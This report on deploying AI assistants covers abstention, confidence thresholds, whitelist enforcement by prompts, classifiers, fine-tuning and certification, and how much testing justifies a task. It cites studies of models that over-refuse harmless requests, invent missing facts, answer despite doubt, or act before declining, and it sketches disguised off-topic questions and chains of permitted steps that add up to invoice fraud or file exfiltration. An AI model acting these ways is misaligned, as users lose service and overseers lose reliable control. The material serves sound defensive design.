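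Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Performance ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no abstention on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Allowing more reasoning generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made abstention worse.

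One experiment supports the argument about grading. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a model after successive stages of training and found that it abstained less after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. A carefully written instruction helped, though they doubt that it fixes the underlying problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, reports that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though they internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

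Newer models have improved on a related measure. The AA-Omniscience results discussed earlier let us calculate how often a model that didn't answer correctly gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. This happened about 89% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in late 2025. The website Live in the Future reports nearly 90% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On the revised questions of autumn 2026, the share was about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1 and only 12% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Some recent models can therefore abstain far more reliably than the models in AbstentionBench might suggest, but not all do. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, so a good score does not establish that a model would ask for the dog's weight.

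### Stopping during a long chain of reasoning

A model's answer to a long problem can't be scored until the model finishes, and by then it has already used the time and computing power. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to estimate after every token how likely the eventual answer is to be right. To train it, they let a model finish many problems and label every partial solution with the final result. If the final answer is wrong, even promising early steps are labeled as failures. Over many solutions, the probe learns how often similar partial solutions succeed.

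The system stops when the estimated chance of success falls below the value of the alternative. If a right answer is worth 1 and passing the problem to a person is worth 0.3, it stops when the estimated chance of success is below 30%.

This simple rule can stop too soon. Suppose the current chance of success is 27%, but the next few steps will reveal either a promising approach with a 90% chance of success (probability 30%) or a dead end (probability 70%). Stopping now is worth 0.3. Continuing, and stopping only at a dead end, is worth 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, before subtracting the penalty for the extra steps. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule always does at least as well as never abstaining if the estimates are perfect, but in cases like this it can do worse than a rule that waits.

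The experiments tested two models, with about four and seven billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. On the competition problems, Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When it abandoned 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at the start or at a fixed point whether to abandon a problem. Qwen2.5-Math rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best such method. Out of 100 problems, however, Phi-3 would finish ten and solve about six, compared with 16 if it finished them all.

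### From short answers to open-ended work

Most of these experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and many used multiple-choice or short factual questions, so their percentages are a poor guide to what a leading model would achieve. The difference in format may matter more than the difference in size, because a test with four options gives the developer a complete list of possible answers and a clear way to mark them, which a letter or a research summary does not.

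Subramani and colleagues found evidence of this problem. On the usefulness score described earlier, averaged over six models, probes raised the best result from 0.78 to 0.88 for tool calls, but only from 0.77 to 0.78 for short summaries of scientific papers. The researchers counted a summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary. A probe can't learn to recognize correct work from such unreliable labels, because a summary with one false number could pass and a good one in different words could fail.

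Open-ended text is easier to handle when the developer wants to avoid one clearly defined fault. When Davidov and colleagues applied their method to toxic language, it abandoned 30% of responses, and their test classified none of the rest as toxic. Checking whether every claim in a report is true is much harder.

Accepting or rejecting the whole output is also wasteful when a document is long. If a report contains 20 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 36%, but rejecting the report would discard mostly good work. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can also express uncertainty by leaving out details, hedging or asking a question. The leave assistant could explain the notice period and pass only the question about holiday pay to HR. To set a threshold for such partial answers, the company would need to mark each claim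 in the assistant's test answers and check whether it left out anything the employee needed.

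## How is a list of permitted tasks enforced?

A confidence threshold does not keep a model to its permitted tasks, because a model can be confident about a question its developer never meant it to answer. Suppose an online furniture shop sets up an assistant for questions about products, orders and returns. A customer who has just bought a desk asks, "Can I deduct this from my taxes?" A general-purpose model will usually try to answer. Its answer may be right, but the shop has never tested the model on tax law, and a customer who relies on a wrong answer could face a penalty.

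The shop can write a whitelist, which is a list of permitted tasks. Any other task is refused or passed to a person. The ways to enforce the list are given below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce the list is to add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. An instruction such as "Answer only questions about our products, orders and returns" takes a minute to write and stops many customers from getting tax advice by accident.

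Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested such prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. They asked permitted questions, plainly off-topic questions, and off-topic questions disguised as permitted ones. A disguised question for the shop might be, "Which of these two desks would give me the larger tax deduction?" The table shows some of the results for English.

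| Model | Permitted questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Restricting a model by prompt therefore worked fairly well with two of the leading models of 2025 and poorly with many others. One failure can also make others more likely. After an HR assistant built on Llama-3.3 answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused 53.0% of plainly off-topic questions, down from 99.6%.

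Lei and colleagues also added a reminder after each question, telling the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still answered 98.3% of permitted ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.6% of permitted questions, down from 96.7%.

### A classifier for out-of-scope requests

The shop can also use a classifier, a separate program that reads each message and decides whether to pass it to the assistant. Developers can train one before they have any customers. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) had GPT-4o write examples of on-topic and off-topic questions for many kinds of assistant. On 17,201 examples held back from training, their best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic questions, and 99% of the questions it flagged were off-topic. It caught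 only 74% to 83% of the harmful requests in three collections from other sources. A test on invented questions can therefore make a classifier look better than it will be in use.

Requests close to the permitted topic are the hardest to sort. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) tried to recognize out-of-scope text from a model's internal activations. This was much harder when permitted and forbidden texts were similar in style and differed only in meaning. The shop's classifier should easily reject a request for a poem about Rome. It may have trouble separating "Does this price include VAT?", a product question, from "Can I reclaim the VAT?", a tax question.

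Classifiers also refuse some permitted requests. In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a classifier caught 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests to a digital assistant and wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 permitted ones. For example, it rejected "sorry i missed that" because it misclassified a request to repeat something as an apology. Most customers ask permitted questions, so even an error rate of about 2% can make wrong refusals a large share of all refusals. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily messages were out of scope, a classifier with these error rates would correctly refuse about 45 messages and wrongly refuse about 20.

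Some messages are only partly out of scope, such as "Where is my desk, and can I deduct it from my taxes?" *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier that makes one yes-or-no decision per message may let the forbidden half through because the other half is relevant. A strict classifier can also block the permitted half along with the forbidden one. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict classifier that Uber uses for its AI assistants. It blocked 92.2% of mixed messages in tests.

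Speed limits the choice of classifier, because every customer waits for its decision. Pal and colleagues wanted a decision within about a tenth of a second. The smallest model they tried was fast enough but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. The model they chose approved at least 99%, but it also approved 15% of a set of attacks. They report that in production, Uber's system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows fewer than 2% of forbidden ones.

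### Fine-tuning a model to decline

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on examples of requests to answer and requests to decline. Yunis, Huo and colleagues compared it with other methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024). In one experiment, they permitted six kinds of language task, such as summarizing, and used mathematics and programming tasks as the examples to decline. They then tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on those tasks and on other kinds of forbidden task.

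| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Familiar forbidden requests refused | New kinds of forbidden request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Classifier using the model's activations | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that makes forbidden requests disrupt the model's internal activations. Ordinary fine-tuning almost eliminated wrong refusals, but it taught the model to decline mostly the kinds of request it had practiced on. If a shop trained its assistant to decline requests for poems and computer code, the assistant might still answer tax questions. Yunis and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked much better when the examples to decline were more varied. Even then, a determined user may get through. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned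 to stay on topic did better than general-purpose models, but that carefully written distractions could still trick them.

Training a model to refuse can also make it refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training only on harmful political requests cut unsafe behavior on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised wrong refusals on a test of harmless requests from 2% to 74%. Adding harmless examples that resembled forbidden ones cut wrong refusals on requests near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The shop should therefore train its assistant to answer one of the VAT questions and refuse the other.

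### Checking the output

An output check screens the assistant's answer before the customer sees it. It can catch a disguised question, because an answer about tax deductions has to mention them even if the question was vague. In *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a filter for harmful content caught 93.2% of harmful responses, compared with 78.6% of harmful requests, while flagging no more than 5% of safe items. However, the shop pays for answers it then discards, and the check comes too late if the assistant has already canceled an order.

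### Domain certification

Tests of a filter cover only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a mathematical guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Write L(y|x) for the probability that a model L gives the answer y to the prompt x. The model has an "atomic certificate" for y if:

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

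A model has a "domain certificate" if the same limit, ε, holds for every answer in a set of forbidden answers. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so in practice researchers certify a model against a finite sample of them.

Their method, VALID, adds a small "guide" model G, trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide never sees the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. The main model writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
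2. The system calculates the probability of that answer under the main model, L(y|x), and under the guide, G(y).
3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most kN, where k is a threshold set by the developer, the system gives the answer.
4. Otherwise, the main model tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines.

An answer can pass only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and the main model has at most T chances to produce it. The probability that the whole system, M, gives the answer is therefore limited:

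M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of the question, however devious, can raise the limit.

Suppose the main model gives each token of its answers a probability of 0.1. The shop's guide gives 0.05 to each token of an answer about furniture and 0.01 to each token of an answer about tax. The main model's probability per token is then 2 times the guide's for furniture and 10 times for tax. If k is 2, the system allows a ratio of up to 4, so it gives the furniture answer and rejects the tax answer. For a tax answer of 20 tokens and a single attempt, the probability that the system gives the answer is at most (4 × 0.01)²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, compared with 10⁻²⁰ for the main model alone.

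These numbers are tiny partly because there are so many ways to word an answer. The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer, not the overall probability of giving a forbidden answer, which Emde and colleagues say is impractical to calculate. They suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. At that limit, any particular forbidden answer would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if 1,000 wordings of the same tax advice each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, customers could receive that advice about 300 times a year.

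Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted text, the limit was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples in all three domains. For medical questions, the main model was Llama-3-8B, and the guide had only 184 million parameters. At the threshold that best separated the two kinds of text, the system rejected 99% of off-topic samples and 1% of medical ones. Under a strict certificate, with an ε of 10⁻⁵, it rejected 15% of permitted answers. On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with an ε of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with 10⁻¹⁰. The off-topic samples concerned subjects such as geography, so these results are weak evidence about requests close to the permitted topic.

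The guarantee is possible because the guide doesn't see the prompt, but this is also a weakness. "Once a year" is a good answer to "How often should I oil an oak table?", so the shop's system might also give it to a customer who asks how often to file a tax return. Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would let the guide detect the change of topic.

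### Hard limits

The strongest mechanisms make it impossible for the assistant to do the forbidden task. In what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The shop could extend this to a lookup table of answers written by its staff, so that the assistant could not give tax advice unless an entry contained it.

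The model can still choose the wrong entry. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested how four models sorted documents that belonged in none of the 16 available categories. Depending on the instructions, two of the models rejected 37% to 64% of these documents, while the other two rejected only 3% to 20% and assigned the rest to a category. The shop's assistant might likewise send its refund policy when a customer asks whether a desk is tax-deductible. A fixed list also excludes every legitimate request that the shop did not foresee.

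Withholding a tool works in a similar way, since an assistant without access to the refund system cannot issue a refund. This matters because a model's words and actions can differ. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that models sometimes declined a request after already calling the tool to carry it out. In one transcript in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a model stated a condition for opening a client's sensitive profile, then requested the profile without enforcing it.

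But withholding a tool does not limit what a model writes. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), researchers asked AI agents questions that the available documents could not answer. When the search tool explicitly refused, three agents declined 83.7% of these questions on average, up from 24.4%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. Even if the shop kept every tax document away from its assistant, the assistant could still answer tax questions from memory.

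Developers can combine mechanisms. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures. The assistant combines a topic classifier with an instruction to say when its documents do not contain an answer. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing simpler guards around guards that rely on machine learning, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully check. Each added filter can also wrongly refuse permitted requests, so two filters that each refuse 3% of them could together refuse almost 6%.

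### Lists of permitted tasks and lists of forbidden tasks

Instead of listing what the assistant may do, the shop could list what it may not do, such as giving tax, legal or medical advice. The two approaches differ most on requests that nobody foresaw. If a customer asks for help with a visa application, a list of permitted tasks excludes the request, while a list of forbidden tasks lets it through. A customer who is wrongly refused may complain, so the shop can find and correct the mistake, but an untested answer about visas may go unnoticed until it has done harm.

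Pal and colleagues compared the approaches on messages to assistants for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack.

| What the classifier received | Attacks blocked | Other out-of-scope messages blocked | Permitted messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| A list of forbidden tasks | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| A whitelist | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
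| A whitelist revised after studying errors | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| The revised whitelist and a list of forbidden tasks | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The list of forbidden tasks caught most attacks but few of the harmless requests that fell outside an assistant's job. The test favors whitelists somewhat, because the researchers labeled the messages using the same whitelist they gave the classifier. A longer list of forbidden tasks would also have caught more, though it could not have covered everything.

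Pal and colleagues conclude that adding a list of forbidden tasks to the revised whitelist does not help, but whether it helps depends on how harmful the missed messages are compared with the wrongly blocked ones. The combination lowered the share of attacks and out-of-scope messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0%. If the shop received 50 such messages among its 1,000 a day, the extra list would stop about one more of them and wrongly block about 44 more permitted messages. That would not be worthwhile just to stop a tax question, but it might be if a single successful attack could expose every customer's address.

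A whitelist works well only if it covers what customers legitimately want. Uber first runs each new list in "shadow mode", in which the classifier records its decisions without blocking anything. Developers can then add the legitimate requests they missed.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden task

Suppose a customer who bought a sofa for their home asks the assistant to add a company name to the order and, in later messages, to change the address to an office and reissue the invoice. The shop permits each of these steps, and the customer never mentions tax, but the new invoice makes a private purchase look like a business expense.

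Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an assistant that may use only two computer commands, one to find files and one to move them. Both seem harmless, but an attacker could have the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

A topic filter that examines one message at a time cannot detect such combinations. Pal and colleagues do not claim that their system stops attacks spread over several messages, and they plan to add checks on whole conversations and individual tool calls. Reviewing every combination in advance is rarely practical, since even 20 permitted actions can form 8,000 sequences of three. Restricting the result is often easier. For example, the shop could block any change to an invoice after delivery, whichever steps led to the request.

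### Errors on permitted requests

A topic filter also doesn't catch wrong answers to permitted questions. If a customer asks how long they have to return a desk, and the assistant answers "60 days" when the policy allows 30, the filter passes both the question and the answer because they are on topic. VALID would probably accept the answer too, since Emde and colleagues warn that a small guide model often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

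An assistant can also complete a permitted task in the wrong way. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks from regulated industries, gives the example of a customer who asks a bank to dispute a payment. The assistant may have to explain the customer's rights, get authorization before it acts and avoid promises that the bank cannot keep. Ordinary software can enforce some of these duties. In *CXBench*, the assistant only drafts a request, and other software submits it once the customer has confirmed the required details. Such software cannot check every statement the assistant makes about returns, so the shop needs to know how often those statements are wrong before it adds returns to the list.

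## How much testing justifies admitting a task class?

Suppose the furniture shop tests its assistant on 100 questions about returns and every answer is right. The assistant's true error rate could still be 3%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly. A test without mistakes only sets an upper limit on the error rate, and the limit depends on the number of questions.

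### The rule of three

Let p be the true error rate and n the number of test questions. If each question is an independent draw from those that customers ask, the chance of a test without errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 3,000 questions without an error. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the shop needs about 4,600 questions.

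*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can claim only that the risk is below about 5%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the usual formula for a margin of error does not work when there are no failures.

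Ten rewordings of one question are not ten independent trials, because an assistant that misreads the policy will probably get all ten wrong. Running the same question ten times doesn't give independent trials either, although it can reveal unstable answers. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model's outputs on multi-step problems can diverge by more than 20–30% between runs.

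### One test set, many task classes

Suppose the shop draws 3,000 questions at random from its records, and 1 question in 50 comes from a business customer. The sample then contains about 60 business questions. If the assistant answers all 3,000 correctly, its overall error rate is below 0.1%, but its error rate on business questions could be as high as 5%. The shop would need to draw about 150,000 questions at random to get 3,000 business questions. Searching its records for business questions would be much less work.

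Testing 50 classes this way again takes 150,000 questions, and each of the 50 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident that all 50 hold, the shop would need about 6,900 clean trials per class, or 345,000 in total. Admitting a few common classes first is more practical.

The number of trials needed also depends on the highest error rate that is acceptable for the class. In the earlier hospital example, referral letters were worth drafting at error rates up to about 14%, and about 20 trials without an error would establish that the rate is that low. Closing duplicate referrals required an error rate below 0.22%, which would take about 1,360 trials without an error to establish.

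The average can be good even when results for one group are poor, as with the leave assistant's answers in Polish, so Wiesbrock would have the developer prove that the target is met for each group separately.

However, adding separate bounds can be too pessimistic, because the caution in the rule of three compounds when people combine several risks, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Suppose a return involves three steps, and the shop tests each one 3,000 times without a failure. Adding the three 0.1% bounds gives 0.3%. But if the three error rates really summed to 0.1%, the chance of no failure in any of the 9,000 trials would be only 5%, so the correct bound for the whole process is 0.1%.

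### When the test finds errors

A model that makes a few errors in testing may still have a low error rate, but showing this takes more questions. The figures below come from the same reasoning as the Clopper–Pearson bound described earlier.

| Errors in the test | 95% upper bound | Questions needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
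| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

A test that allows no errors will often reject a good model. If the permitted error rate is 1 in 1,000, a model with an error rate of 1 in 2,000 has only about a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without a mistake. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of questions needed to limit both the risk of rejecting such a model and the risk of accepting one that errs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Holding each risk to 5% takes about 31,500 questions.

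The shop should decide how long the test will be and how many errors to allow before testing begins. If no errors are allowed, an assistant that errs once in 1,000 questions has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-question test. If the shop gives it ten such tests, each with new questions, its chance of passing at least one is about 40%.

### Errors in the answer key

Suppose the shop's staff write the reference answers and get 1% of them wrong. In a test of 3,000 questions, a perfect assistant would appear to make 30 errors. A second employee can resolve these disagreements by checking the policy.

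Comparing the assistant's answers with an answer key won't reveal errors that both share, perhaps because both rely on last year's policy. If the marking process misses a share m of the assistant's errors, the bound for a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)). If it misses 20%, the shop needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000 to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very large tests feasible, so doubts about the marking can now limit confidence more than the number of trials does.

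### Failures too rare to test for

In 1993, two papers argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates expected of life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

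Fixing faults during testing does not solve the problem. In one program Butler and Finelli examined, the share of inputs causing a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. By extrapolating, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and the remaining ones take longer to find and each matter less. In data from a command and control system, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also calculate that if an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without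 failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failing is only 50%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the rule of three to self-driving cars. In 2013, human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same cars.

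Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has since reported 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, 94% fewer than the 50 expected from a human benchmark for the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but even if nobody had died, the mileage would still be too low to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, and that critics want more independent evaluation.

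Evidence from one city does not automatically apply to the next. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant difference. Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average. But human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, so the Atlanta miles alone are weak evidence about serious injuries.

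Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The shop's assistant can also be tested quickly, because many copies can answer separate questions at once, but someone must still judge the answers. At two minutes each, checking 3,000 answers takes 100 hours, while checking the 3 million needed to show an error rate below 1 in a million takes about 50 working years.

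Testing alone can therefore justify modest claims, such as an error rate below 1% on questions about returns. Even these claims require far more reliability than some common measures of AI progress do. For example, the evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time.

### Prior evidence and simpler designs

Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed to show that failures are rare. In a simple version of the calculation that Littlewood and Strigini use, this evidence counts as b additional clean trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate after n new clean trials becomes 3/(b + n). If the shop counts its experience with a similar assistant as 2,000 clean trials, it needs only 1,000 new ones to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

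The 2,000 is hard to justify. Past success is weaker evidence than it looks. If a development method has met its target in all of s earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed in the next one at (s + 1)/(s + 2). After eight successes, that is 90%, far too low to support a claim about one-in-a-billion failures. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses claiming very low accident rates are often wrong.

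A better design can reduce the amount of testing needed. The shop could have ordinary software calculate the last date for a return, so the model only has to identify the order. It could also add a check on refunds. If the model proposes a wrong refund in at most 1% of cases and the check stops at least 99% of those, at most 1 case in 10,000 ends in a wrong refund. The shop could support each figure with about 300 error-free trials, whereas testing the whole process directly would take 30,000.

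The multiplication works only if the check stops the model's actual mistakes as often as it stopped the mistakes in its test. A fixed rule that no refund may exceed the purchase price is less likely to share the model's weaknesses than a second language model, which may get the same questions wrong.

### A staged release

Some evidence can come only from using the system. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini suggest accepting less demanding requirements early in a system's life and openly deciding how much risk is acceptable. A staged release keeps that risk small by requiring evidence at each stage before people reduce their checks. Utah, for example, uses three phases of review for its AI prescription renewals.

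The shop could use the following plan, with invented numbers, for questions about returns. A serious error here means misstating a deadline or an amount of money.

| Stage | How it works | Condition for advancing | Upper bound if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Staff answer customers without seeing the assistant's drafts, then compare the two | No serious errors in 300 drafts | 1% |
| Full review before action | Staff approve or correct each draft before sending it | At most 1 serious error in 950 drafts | 0.5% |
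| Review afterward | The assistant answers directly, and staff check every answer within a day | At most 2 serious errors in 3,150 answers | 0.2% |
| Sampling | Staff check a random 10% of answers and all complaints | None, as this is the final stage | Depends on continued checks |

Silent running puts no customer at risk, but the shop can't learn from it how customers would respond to the assistant's answers. Full review provides that information while staff can still stop a mistake, although a tired reviewer may approve a bad draft. By the time the assistant answers customers directly, the shop has evidence that its error rate is below 0.5%, so the next 3,150 answers should contain no more than about 16 serious errors on average. Staff can correct each one within a day.

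The shop should also set a minimum duration for each stage. If it gets 200 questions a day about returns, it could collect 300 drafts in two days and miss the unusual questions that follow a January sale. Rare classes take much longer to test. If customers ask about returning custom-made furniture twice a week, collecting 300 cases takes almost three years, so the shop may have to keep reviewing every draft.

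Rules for withdrawing the assistant are easiest to agree on before anything goes wrong. The shop could return the class to full review if later review finds a third serious error. It could stop the assistant immediately after an error it cannot reverse, or after several customers receive the same wrong answer. After a repair, the shop should start a new count rather than drop the old errors from the previous one.

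### Updates and new users

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Confidence in the repaired system is justified only after it has run for a long time without failing. Replacing a language model is a much larger change than a typical repair, so 3,000 trials without a failure on the old model prove little by themselves about the new one.

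Vinay warns that changing a model's settings can disrupt previously stable behavior. Shortening inputs or switching to a weaker model to cut costs can also reduce accuracy without triggering an alert. The shop should record the model version, settings, instructions and policy documents used in each test, and retest when any of them changes, even if the change does not look like an update.

Reusing old test questions reduces the work of retesting. If the new assistant gives the same answers as the old one on 2,950 of 3,000 questions that staff have already checked, staff need to examine only the other 50 answers. The shop should also add new questions, because developers may have adjusted the assistant to suit the old ones. It can then repeat the staged release, with shorter stages if the change is small and the retest goes well.

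A change in users can weaken the evidence even if the assistant stays the same. In the earlier test, 60 of the 3,000 questions came from businesses, too few to rule out an error rate of up to 5% on business questions. If businesses start sending 20% of questions, the upper bound on the overall error rate therefore rises from 0.1% to 1%. Wiesbrock proposes reweighting the old results to match the new mix, but this also changes how much confidence they support.

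### Detecting a drop before the outcomes arrive

The shop may not learn about a wrong answer for weeks. If the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a desk when the limit is 30, she may find out only when staff refuse the return on day 45. At 200 answers a day, the assistant will have given another 9,000 by then.

Random checks don't depend on complaints. By the rule of three, if the error rate is p, about 3/p checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the rate jumps to 2%, the shop needs about 150 checks. At 20 checks a day, this takes seven or eight days, and about 30 customers receive wrong answers in the meantime. If the shop checked every answer, it would reach 150 checks in less than a day.

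The shop can also test the assistant every morning on a fixed set of questions with known answers. This may quickly reveal a change in the model, but not a change in what customers ask. To detect the latter, the shop can track the mix of questions and the share that the assistant declines.

A similar method estimates reliability from current conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a self-parking car that measures conditions such as light, fog and rain. A statistical model uses these measurements to estimate how well the car can detect objects and how uncertain that estimate is. This method can identify bad conditions before a collision happens, but it can miss a danger that nobody included in the model.

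Complaints remain useful if the shop groups them by the date of the original answer. Recent answers seem better than old ones because customers have had less time to complain. If 20% of complaints usually arrive within a week, two complaints about last week's answers suggest there will be about ten in total.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Medical regulators have to decide how much new evidence an update requires. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to submit a new application when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A company that frequently improves its model could spend much of its time waiting for approval.

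A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application for a medical device. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The plan has three parts (Federal Register, 2024): the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Labeling and quality-system duties still apply, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

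For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to miss no more than 2% of fractures in a fresh test, and require the company to keep using the old version if the new one fails. The company must still run the test, but it can't lower the standard after a disappointing result. The furniture shop could write a similar plan for updates to its assistant.

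Such plans suit changes that a company can foresee and control. A company that rents a language model may not know what its supplier will change next, so it may need a contract that keeps the current version available until it has tested the new one.

In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before approval and monitor them afterward. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the proposal as a "competency-based approach". It would assess risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this structure but asks the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

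## How much error can human review catch?

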